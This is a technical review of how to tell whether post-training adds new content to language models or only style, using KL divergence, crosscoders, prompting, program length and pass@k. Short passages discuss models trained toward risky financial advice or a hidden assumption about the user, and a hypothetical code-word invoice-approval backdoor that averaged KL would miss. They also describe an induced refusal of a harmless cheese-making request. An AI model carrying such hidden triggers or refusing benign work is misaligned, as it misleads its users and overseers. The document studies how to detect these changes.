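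Changing the thinking-mode setting separates style from content more cleanly, because the weights and the worked solution stay the same. In Qwen3-8B, with the student's thinking mode off, turning the teacher's on raised the KL by 0.23 nats per style word and 0.14 per unclassified token, but by only 0.01 per mathematical word. Thinking mode also changes how a model approaches a problem, so the separation is not complete.

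Zhao and colleagues were interested in these figures because they train the student to match the teacher, and large divergences on style words could dominate the training. They capped how much any one possible next token could add to the loss, which prevented a drop in performance in Qwen3-1.7B. The largest divergences were therefore probably not the most useful to learn from. But the cap applied to every kind of word, so the result doesn't show that style words caused the drop.

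### Where content carries the divergence

Factual words add to the KL when training teaches facts that the reference model lacked. Suppose a company trains a model on its internal documents, and the model learns that the head office is on Harbour Street. If the reference model gave that name a probability of one in 5,000, the name adds 8.5 nats, even with no change in style. The knowledge words in Lin and colleagues' examples were unshifted at least partly because the base model had already read about the topics of the questions, so that result should not be extended to training on new information.

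The choice of prompts also matters. Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been trained to give risky financial advice. They used a language model to compare its responses to ordinary user requests with those of the original model. The two models differed in harmful or unethical advice on only 3.4% of the prompts, and in all of those cases the trained model gave the advice. They differed in length on 82.6% of the prompts, with the trained model averaging 68 tokens per response and the original 496.

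Kempf and colleagues did not measure KL in this experiment, but a KL averaged over these prompts would probably reflect brevity far more than bad advice. On prompts about investments, bad advice could account for a much larger share. They also tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and none of their methods detected this from ordinary prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. So if content accounts for only a small share of the KL on general prompts, that is weak evidence that the model's content has barely changed.

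### What counts as a style token

The studies agree that small words and markup diverge more than their share, but they do not agree on which tokens are stylistic.

| Study | Counted as form | Counted as content or relevant to the task | How the tokens were sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Greetings, connectives, list openers, disclaimers, refusals | Words that carry knowledge, such as names and measurements | By reading the most frequently shifted tokens |
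| Zhao and colleagues | 66 listed words, including "so", "wait", "method" and "large" | Numerals, operators and listed words such as "prime" and "larger" | By fixed word lists |
| Huan and colleagues | No separate class for style; they contrast relevant with irrelevant tokens | Logical words such as "but" and "so", and words needed for the task | By reading examples and frequent words |
| Kempf and colleagues | Markup and minor wording | Broader differences in behaviour | By a language model's description of what follows |

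Zhao and colleagues count "but" as a style word, while Huan and colleagues count it as a useful logical word. Zhao and colleagues also list "large" under style but "larger" under mathematics. Their style words include "strategy", "approach" and "method", which often introduce the choices that distinguish one solution from another.

Markup can be content too. In the resignation email, the user asked for a title in double angular brackets, and those brackets were among the few tokens that the RL model shifted. A token-type classifier would label them as formatting, but the response would be wrong without them.

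Refusals are the most serious case. Suppose a base model answers a dangerous request 95% of the time, and after training it refuses 95% of the time. The KL at the first word that distinguishes a refusal from an answer, perhaps "sorry", is 2.65 nats. Lin and colleagues would count this word as a stylistic token related to safety, but the model has switched from helping to refusing, which users would consider a change in content.

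Anyone can repeat a classification that uses fixed word lists. Looking at what follows a token gives a better idea of what the token does, but requires more sampling and a judge that can make mistakes. *Sparse but Critical* takes a more direct approach and swaps tokens between a base model and an RL model wherever their divergence passes a small threshold, to see whether the final answers change.

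### Chat templates and the assistant persona

Chat models also use special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. These template tokens are easy to identify, so studying them doesn't require classifying ordinary words. They are persona markers in that they cue the model to respond as an assistant.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines what chat training changed inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It uses a crosscoder, which breaks down the internal activations of the base and chat models into a shared set of features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. A feature that helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations is called chat-only.

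The crosscoder had about 74,000 features. Only 134 were chat-only, and 40% of those were active mainly on template tokens. Some of the chat-only features responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or requests for a response of a certain length. An earlier version of the method classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but about two thirds of them were also in the base model.

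Minder and colleagues then tested how much these tokens affect the output. They built a hybrid by running the base model's middle-layer activations through the chat model's upper layers, then compared its next-token predictions with those of the full chat model on 512 responses that the chat model had written. In a second hybrid, they kept the chat model's own activations on template tokens and used the base model's everywhere else.

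With the template activations kept, the KL was 0.507 nats per token over the first nine tokens and 0.239 over whole responses. The percentages reported for related tests imply that the untreated hybrid had a KL of about 1 nat per token over the first nine tokens, so keeping the template activations removed about half of the divergence there. The untreated hybrid's KL over whole responses was less than a third of its KL over the first nine tokens, so keeping the activations removed a smaller share of it, probably no more than a third.

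These figures measure how far a hybrid model is from the chat model, not how far the chat model is from the base model. The hybrid already contains half of the chat model, and its distribution comes first in the KL formula, where the trained model's usually goes. Minder and colleagues also left out the first token of each response, because the chat model predicts it directly from the template and keeping the template activations would have made the match almost perfect. That is fair for their purpose, but it also removes the token where a greeting would normally begin.

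Their results also help show how much openings contribute to the total KL. If a 300-token response has an average KL of 0.33 nats per token, with 1 nat at each of the first nine tokens, the opening contributes 9 of the 99 nats. KL per token can therefore be much higher at the start of a response even when more than 90% of the total comes later.

Template tokens can affect content as well as form. The template that opens the model's turn comes after the user's message, so the activations there can hold the model's interpretation of the request and its decision about how to respond. Minder and colleagues cite other research that found refusals depend on information gathered at these tokens. They also strengthened a feature that normally activates on harmful requests, then asked the chat model how to make cheese. It first refused to give instructions, then offered some general information about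 the process. Restoring the template activations in the hybrid could therefore restore decisions such as whether to refuse, as well as the assistant's tone.

The same method found no features exclusive to the trained model in two narrower cases, a Gemma model trained further on medical text and a small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Chat training may well be unusual in how much it adds. But a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation.

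### The prompted reference

A more practical way to remove format and persona from KL is to supply them to the reference model. Researchers can give the base model a prompt with instructions or examples in the assistant's style, and measure the trained model's KL from this prompted reference. The trained model gets the ordinary request. If q is the bare base model and q_c is the base model with the prompt c, the reduction in KL is

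KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q_c) = average over y written by p of log [q_c(y) / q(y)]

The trained model's entropy cancels out, so the reduction is how much the prompt raises, on average, the log-probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's responses. It can be negative if the prompt makes those responses less likely.

In the Canberra example from the first section, suppose a prompt raises the base model's rate of greetings from 10% to 85%, and its use of bullets after a greeting from 20% to 75%. A second prompt has the same effects and adds a hint that leads the base model to name Canberra 95% of the time, as often as the trained model does.

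| Source of KL (nats) | Bare base model | With format prompt | With format prompt and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1.758 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Layout | 0.749 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Answer | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Total | 2.52 | 0.034 | 0.017 |

The format prompt removes almost 99% of the KL, and the answer's share of the remainder rises from under 1% to about half. The second prompt makes the improvement in the answer disappear, so anyone who didn't check what the prompt contained would attribute the whole reduction to format.

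Lin and colleagues give the best evidence of how much a prompt can supply. Given only a question, base models often repeat it, invent further questions or add background instead of answering. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples before each request. The example answers acknowledge the question, list details, and close with a friendly summary and a safety disclaimer. The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 requests from nine datasets and rated the responses for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the strongest base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with both SFT and preference training.

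This shows that a short prompt can make a base model about as useful as some chat models of 2023, but the KL between them could still be large, because two models can receive the same ratings for quite different text. Checking this would require the base model's probabilities for the chat model's responses, with and without the prompt.

A prompt like URIAL can also add content. One of its example requests is about how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. A good answer contains information about interrogation and an attitude to the law, and the disclaimers show the base model when to be cautious. Lin and colleagues also describe a method that searches 800,000 instructions and answers for the ones most like the current request, so the prompt might contain the answer itself, as the teacher's prompt does in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A prompted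 reference may also remove some of the KL from sharpening, because in earlier measurements worked examples left a base model's outputs nearly as narrow as an aligned model's.

Some of the KL that remains still comes from style, so a poor prompt makes the trained model appear to have learned more than it has. If the prompt raised the rate of greetings to only 50%, the opening would still contribute 0.37 nats, over 20 times as much as the answer.

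Comparing several prompts would help separate form from content. Lin and colleagues compare URIAL with examples whose answers are in a plain style. A researcher could also keep the facts in the two sets of answers identical, so that the extra reduction in KL from the restyled version would be mostly due to form. The examples should be on different subjects from the test questions. The base model's accuracy should also be measured with and without the prompt. If a supposedly stylistic prompt raises accuracy, it has supplied some content or helped the model use what it knew, so format can't explain all of the reduction in KL.

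## What counts as new content, and what KL can say about it

Even when a prompt supplies the format, deciding whether the remaining KL reflects new content requires a definition of "new". Requiring that the reference model gave the content zero probability is too strict, because ordinary language models never give any text zero probability. Their final step, the softmax, makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of a score, which is never zero. Every finite text therefore has some probability, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. A network with random weights also gives every finite text some probability, so by this definition even pretraining would teach a model nothing new.

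Defining new content as anything whose probability under the base model is below a small threshold, rather than exactly zero, also fails if the threshold applies to individual texts. A base model with an entropy of 1 nat per token assigns a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ to a typical 200-token response that it generates itself, so its ordinary output would count as new. A threshold only makes sense for a kind of behaviour, such as proving a theorem or refusing a request, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that qualify.

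### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define accessible support as the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search or the like. They call post-training capability elicitation when it makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and capability creation when it adds behaviours to the set.

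With plain sampling, a behaviour with probability z appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − z)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3/z attempts. That is 3,000 attempts for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 3 billion for a one-in-a-billion one.

Li and Liu divide post-training into four regimes.

| Regime | Before training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training examples cover it | Using bullet points, which a tenth of responses already do |
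| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but appears in a large enough sample | A proof that one attempt in a thousand gets right |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | The behaviour depends on a run of unlikely intermediate steps | A software repair that takes ten unusual edits in a row |
| Unsupported | Nothing the model generates reaches the behaviour | Giving a 12-digit account number that a bank issued after pretraining |

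If each of the ten edits in the software repair has a probability of 0.05, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 10¹³ tries. A search that tests each edit and keeps the ones that work needs about 20 tries per edit, or 200 in all. Reward alone could not teach this repair, because the model would almost never complete it. Li and Liu therefore credit such discoveries to search, tools, step-by-step checking or interaction with an environment, rather than to reinforcement learning itself. They also reject the view that SFT is weaker because it can only imitate. SFT on solutions found by search can teach behaviour that the model would not have found by itself, so a fair comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning has to state where the examples came from.

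Strictly, the unsupported regime includes only outputs with a probability of zero. A softmax model never assigns exactly zero, so in practice "unsupported" has to mean that an output's probability is too small for it to appear in any feasible number of samples.

Li and Liu support this scheme with what they call a free-energy argument. They describe post-training as minimising

F(p) = average of E(y) under p + β KL(p‖q)

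where the energy E(y) is low for responses that the training signal favours. If the energy is minus the reward, this is the KL-penalised objective from earlier with its sign reversed. For SFT, they work backwards from the distribution of example responses, d(y), to the energy that would make it the optimum:

E(y) = −β log [d(y)/q(y)]

Both methods then reweight the reference model and differ only in what determines the energies. If the examples contain a response that the reference model almost never gives, the size of that response's energy grows without limit as its probability under the reference model approaches zero. Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

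However, the formula does not really set a boundary between elicitation and creation. With β = 0.1, an example response that always appears in the data has an energy of −0.69 if the reference model produced it once in a thousand attempts and −2.07 if it produced it once in a billion, and the energy changes smoothly between those values. Reweighting does not set a limit either because, as noted earlier, it can reach any distribution over the same texts. The budget separates elicitation from creation, and someone has to choose it. Li and Liu largely accept this. They call accessible support a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it, and say that it depends on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation and the compute available.

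### Three cases that test the definition

The first case is a rare skill that training makes reliable, such as the proof that used to succeed once in a thousand attempts. Training counts as eliciting this skill if the original model is allowed 3,000 attempts, and as creating it if the model is allowed only one. Allowing 3,000 seems right for proofs, because a program can check them and discard the failures, but wrong for medical advice, because a patient who received a thousand different answers would have no way to pick out the good one.

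When a task combines known skills, whether training added something new can depend on whether we judge each step or the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. Training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, so the model now completes the task 82% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at each familiar step, yet the base model would almost certainly not have completed the whole task in a thousand attempts. Anyone claiming novelty therefore has to specify which level they mean. The KL is 12.7 nats either way, if the model attempts every step and nothing else changes.

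Facts supplied by the training text should be the clearest case of new content. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news-style passages about changes in the world. Its score on multiple-choice questions about them rose from 15.5% to 40.9%. The model could not have known these facts before training, but it could have guessed most of the right options within a few dozen tries. A test based on repeated sampling would therefore count the answers as already accessible, even though the model had no way of knowing which were right.

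Open-ended questions reduce this problem because lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name or a number. More generally, the definition works only if the method for selecting successful answers doesn't supply the missing knowledge. A proof checker mostly meets this condition because the model still has to write the proof, but an answer key for multiple-choice factual questions does not.

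### The least KL a change can cost

Let z be the probability of a behaviour under the reference model and a its probability under the trained model. Applying the chain rule for content and wording, with "the behaviour occurs" and "it does not" as the only two kinds of content, gives

KL(p‖q) ≥ a log(a/z) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − z)]

The two sides are equal if training changes how often the behaviour occurs but not the relative proportions of all other details. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the model that achieves this minimum for a given success rate the matched-success Razor policy. This policy extends Dymetman's filtered model to success rates below 100%. The paper proves that a self-distilled model's KL above the minimum equals its KL divergence from this policy.

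| Change | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 8.2% to 25.5% | 0.13 |
| A one-in-a-billion behaviour rises to 1% | 0.15 |
| A one-in-a-million behaviour rises to 5% | 0.49 |
| A stock opening rises from 1% to 100% | 4.6 |
| A one-in-a-billion behaviour rises to 52% | 10 |
| A one-in-a-billion behaviour rises to 100% | 20.7 |

Always opening with a phrase that the base model used 1% of the time adds about 34 times as much KL as tripling the accuracy. For the invented news, the two scores imply a KL of at least 0.19 nats. Padmanabhan and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers to each question, so the minimum for a single answer is a fifth of that, or 0.04 nats. The actual KL may have been much higher, but it didn't need to be for the model to learn the facts.

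The same formula also gives upper limits. If the KL is 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour can have risen to at most 6%, and if the KL is 10 nats, to at most about 52%. A low enough KL can therefore rule out that a very rare behaviour has become dependable. KL cannot establish that any such behaviour has appeared, because a greeting and a bullet marker alone produced nearly 11 nats in the Canberra example.

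These limits apply to the KL of whole responses, which is often too large for them to be informative. A KL of 20.7 nats is enough for a behaviour to go from one in a billion responses to all of them. The reinforcement-learning model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics diverged from its base by 0.084 nats per token, which adds up to 21 nats over a 250-token response. When the KL is an average over prompts, the limits also apply only to averages over those prompts. If the mean over 1,000 prompts is 0.1 nats, one prompt could have a KL of 100 nats and the rest zero, which is enough to make a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ certain on that prompt.

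### "The KL is large, so the model learned a lot"

This inference correctly assumes that whatever a model learns adds to KL once it shows in the outputs. But it also assumes, wrongly, that the amount of KL is proportional to the amount learned. The same rule adds to KL again in every response. A rule to open with a certain phrase adds 4.6 nats to the average over any set of prompts, while ten thousand new facts add almost nothing on prompts that do not ask about them.

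A large KL is a good reason to look for new content if the reference model already has a good format prompt, the comparison covers responses of similar length, and the surprise shift is positive, so that sharpening cannot be the whole explanation. A KL of 20 nats, for example, means that the trained model's responses are typically hundreds of millions of times more likely under the trained model than under the reference, and something in the training must have caused that. Someone still has to read or test the responses, since the remaining KL could come from a quirk of phrasing that the prompt didn't reproduce.

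### "The KL is small, so the model learned nothing new"

The argument here is that a new behaviour must start out improbable, that making an improbable behaviour common requires a large KL, and that a small KL therefore rules out a new behaviour. This is the strongest of the three inferences because its second premise is a theorem. If the KL of whole responses is below half a nat on prompts that call for a certain behaviour, and the reference model showed that behaviour once in a million responses, the trained model shows it in at most about 5% of responses.

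But a new behaviour can matter even if it is rare. A response that reveals how to make a weapon would be a serious change at a rate of 1%, and 0.15 nats is enough to raise its rate from one in a billion to 1%. The first premise can fail too. In the renting example, always recommending renting would be a new policy, but it requires only 0.69 nats because neither recommendation was improbable to begin with.

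Dependence on the choice of prompts is probably KL's most serious weakness as a measure of new content. Suppose a developer trains a model to approve any invoice that contains a certain code word. If one test prompt in 10,000 contains the word and the KL on that prompt is 20 nats, it adds only 0.002 nats to the average. If no test prompt contains the word, the measured KL may be zero.

### "The KL falls on style tokens, so the training was superficial"

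This inference holds only if most of the total KL falls on style tokens, the KL at a token reflects a change in what that token itself expresses, and style tokens carry no content. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt all three. Most studies report counts and averages instead of shares of the total, a word such as "But" can introduce a correction, and "sorry" can begin a refusal.

The best defence relies on evidence other than KL. Lin and colleagues used a short prompt to make base models about as useful as some chat models. If so little text can produce the improvement, the base model must already have had most of what it needed. This argument rests on how much information a model has to receive, which researchers can measure directly. Swapping tokens between the base and post-trained models, which a later section covers, is also a more direct test than sorting tokens by type.

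### RL's Razor: KL and forgetting

KL is best supported as a predictor of what a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and coding. At the same level of success on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models had forgotten much less than the SFT models.

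To find out why, they used a small network that labels a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. As with language, many different output distributions are correct on this task. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. This is the image classifier behind the R² of 0.96 for forward KL given earlier. Over hundreds of runs, the reverse KL measured on the digit task, the direction used for most figures here, explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of change in the weights or internal activations explained more than 58%.

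Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the small network on labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to its starting point. With this version of SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They concluded that forgetting depends on the distribution a model ends up with, and that the type of training matters only through its effect on that distribution. They call the tendency of reinforcement learning to find a nearby solution "RL's Razor". In the chemistry task, they traced this tendency to training on the model's own outputs. A method that reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

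Other experiments support the ranking of the two methods more strongly than they support KL as a general measure of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. The table gives some of their results. "Self-SFT" is SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, and the drop is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

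| Model and training | Task | Forward KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, self-SFT | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT on another model's answers | General knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest performance drop in every combination of model and task. Across tasks, however, forgetting was severe in one case with a KL of 3 and absent in another with a KL of 70. Differences in response length may explain part of this, if the KL values are summed over whole responses.

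Padmanabhan and colleagues found positive correlations between KL and forgetting, from 0.22 to 0.54, when they trained on the invented news. When they trained on biomedical text, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation rests on few models, so the individual values mean little, but together they are hard to reconcile with a universal law linking KL to forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that performance on an earlier task fell as KL rose under evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the better ones. It reports no association between KL and performance on the earlier task under GRPO.

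A likely reason for the mixed results is that researchers measure KL on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on the reward lost on an old task, and this bound depends on the KL measured on that task. Staying close to the old model on new prompts protects old skills only if the old and new prompts are similar enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the model's internals instead and finds that SFT disrupts more of the attention-head circuits behind old skills than reinforcement learning does.

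A model trained on its own outputs can still forget much of what it learned. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or self-distillation on the model's own responses. After the mathematics stage, the self-distilled model scored 56.4% on a mathematics competition, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, while the GRPO model finished above the original in every category. They attribute the drop to KL above the minimum needed for success. However, they measured drift in weights and response embeddings rather than KL, so this explanation remains a theoretical prediction.

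A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing knowledge because, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, it may be answering in the wrong format. They therefore compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the base model, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so the SFT model had changed in more than format. Padmanabhan and colleagues' models mainly lost skills that post-training had added. After SFT on the invented news, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on difficult mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, close to its base model's 27.4%, while its scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

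### Measuring adaptation by program length

The original 2023 superficial alignment hypothesis also held that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples, small changes to the weights or a good prompt can adapt a base model. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) argues that the two sides lacked a common definition and proposes one based on program length.

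For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

C(T_δ) is the same quantity without access to the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small for a pretrained model. The critics' finding no longer contradicts this, because a higher target score may need a longer program.

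Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the length by adding the size of a Python script to the sizes of any prompt, training examples or extra weights it uses. They count text at its compressed size, which they estimate as its negative log probability under the model, in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the length.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The prompting scripts take up 3,704 bits, so if this program used prompting, as the shortest ones usually did, the prompt itself added only about 650 bits. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise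 instructions required longer programs, just over a megabyte for the best scores.

The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. To reach its best GSM8K score, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits, and the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed one of about 6 gigabytes. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. This suggests that post-training mainly lets much shorter programs reach strong performance, although it also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, so the researchers ran two more tasks to check.

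Program length counts a rule once, however many responses it affects. Suppose one company trains a model to open every response with a greeting that it used to give once in a thousand attempts. Another trains it on 5,000 unrelated street names, each of which the model would have guessed one time in 5,000. The greeting adds 6.9 nats of KL per response, and the street names add 8.5 on prompts that ask for a street. The greeting takes one line of instructions to specify, perhaps a few hundred bits, while the street names take about 61,000 bits because each must be given separately. Measured by program length, the second company added far more information, even though the KL per response is similar.

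But a short program can still supply something new. The 12-digit account number takes only 40 bits, and an original algorithm might take a few hundred. Program length also leaves out the effort of finding the program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure treats a prompt that took a year of experiments the same as an equally long one written in a minute. A short program can also supply only form. Some of the jump on GSM8K, for example, probably came from getting the base model to answer the question and present the result in the expected way.

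The estimates also have technical limits. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound. These lengths exclude code in standard software libraries. Nobody has a good way to estimate C(T_δ), the length without the model, so the difference between the two lengths, which would show how much a model knows about a task, remains unmeasured. No principled cutoff separates short programs from long ones, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against length and do not label any particular adaptation superficial.

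## Testing for new behaviour by repeated sampling

Researchers can test whether training taught a model a new skill by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the original model solves in 256 attempts what the trained model solves in one, it already had the skill, and training made it more reliable rather than teaching it something new. If only the trained model ever succeeds, training may have added a new skill.

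### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k attempts shows only whether at least one is correct, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1 and very noisy. Yue and colleagues use a standard alternative. They draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n independent attempts are as good a sample as k fresh ones. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 56 contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate is again either 0 or 1 for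 each problem, so the last point on a pass@k curve is the noisiest.

Average pass@1 over several problems can rise while average pass@k falls. For large enough k, this happens if training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers it on problem B from 0.05 to zero.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 17.5% | 52.9% | 98.1% |
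| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at five. The improvement on A requires a KL divergence of at least 0.79 nats on that prompt, while never solving B requires only 0.05 nats, because the base model rarely solved it.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison for RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models included base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and visual reasoning, they started from models that already had some post-training. They gave the base models no worked examples.

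With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

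Over 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell by much less, from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, pass@256 first rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

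Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They took 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems and measured their perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the surprise shift per token was negative, as expected from sharpening.

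That is good evidence that the solutions had ordinary probabilities under the base model, but it comes from only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token with a probability of one in a thousand, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, even though the base model would take that step only once in a thousand attempts.

A post-trained model can also beat its base model on this test. Yue and colleagues examined a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every k.

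### Adjusting the temperature

A trained model might fall behind the base model at large k only because its attempts are too alike. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until the entropy of its outputs matched the base model's. On one competition set, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly doubled the entropy, from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

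However, a higher temperature cannot undo everything that training did to the distribution. It flattens each next-token choice, which differs from flattening the distribution over whole solutions, as the earlier two-token example showed.

Varying the starting model's temperature can also help it. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) used the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME to compare Qwen3-4B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. With more attempts at a single temperature, Qwen3-4B narrowed the gap but never closed it. When Wu and colleagues pooled its attempts at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it matched the trained model. Each model missed three problems, including one that the other solved.

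Models seem to solve different hard problems at different temperatures. In a separate test, raising the number of attempts per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 at a temperature of 0.7 produced no further valid solutions, while spreading attempts across temperatures solved more problems. Some of the differences between temperatures may be luck. Qwen3-4B solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9, but if its true success rate at 0.9 were also 2 in 1,024, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 13% of the time.

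The comparison also favours the starting model, because the trained model ran only at 1.4. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode had already been post-trained, so the result covers only what one further round of reinforcement learning added, not what post-training as a whole adds to a base model.

### Agents and the Sharpening Tax

Pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and code, so it may be unsurprising that base models can solve such problems. Examples of using tools over many steps are much rarer in that text. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families on three agent benchmarks: BFCL and ACEBench, which test the use of software tools, and WebShop, where the model must find and buy the right product in a simulated online shop.

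The largest Gemma model, gemma-4-31B, shows the pattern most clearly. Post-training raised the share of WebShop tasks that the model never solved in 128 attempts from 12.4% to 44.0%, and the share that it solved every time from zero to 26.0%. Fewer tasks were therefore solved only some of the time. The base model overtook its post-trained version at about three attempts per task. The smallest Gemma base model had still not overtaken its post-trained version at 128 attempts.

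Oh and colleagues summarise the two pass@k curves in one number. For each model they compute how much it gains from retrying:

S(K) = Σₖ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The score is zero if retries never help, and it approaches 1 if failed tasks tend to succeed only on the last attempt. The Sharpening Tax is the difference between the two models:

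Tax(K) = S_base(K) − S_post(K)

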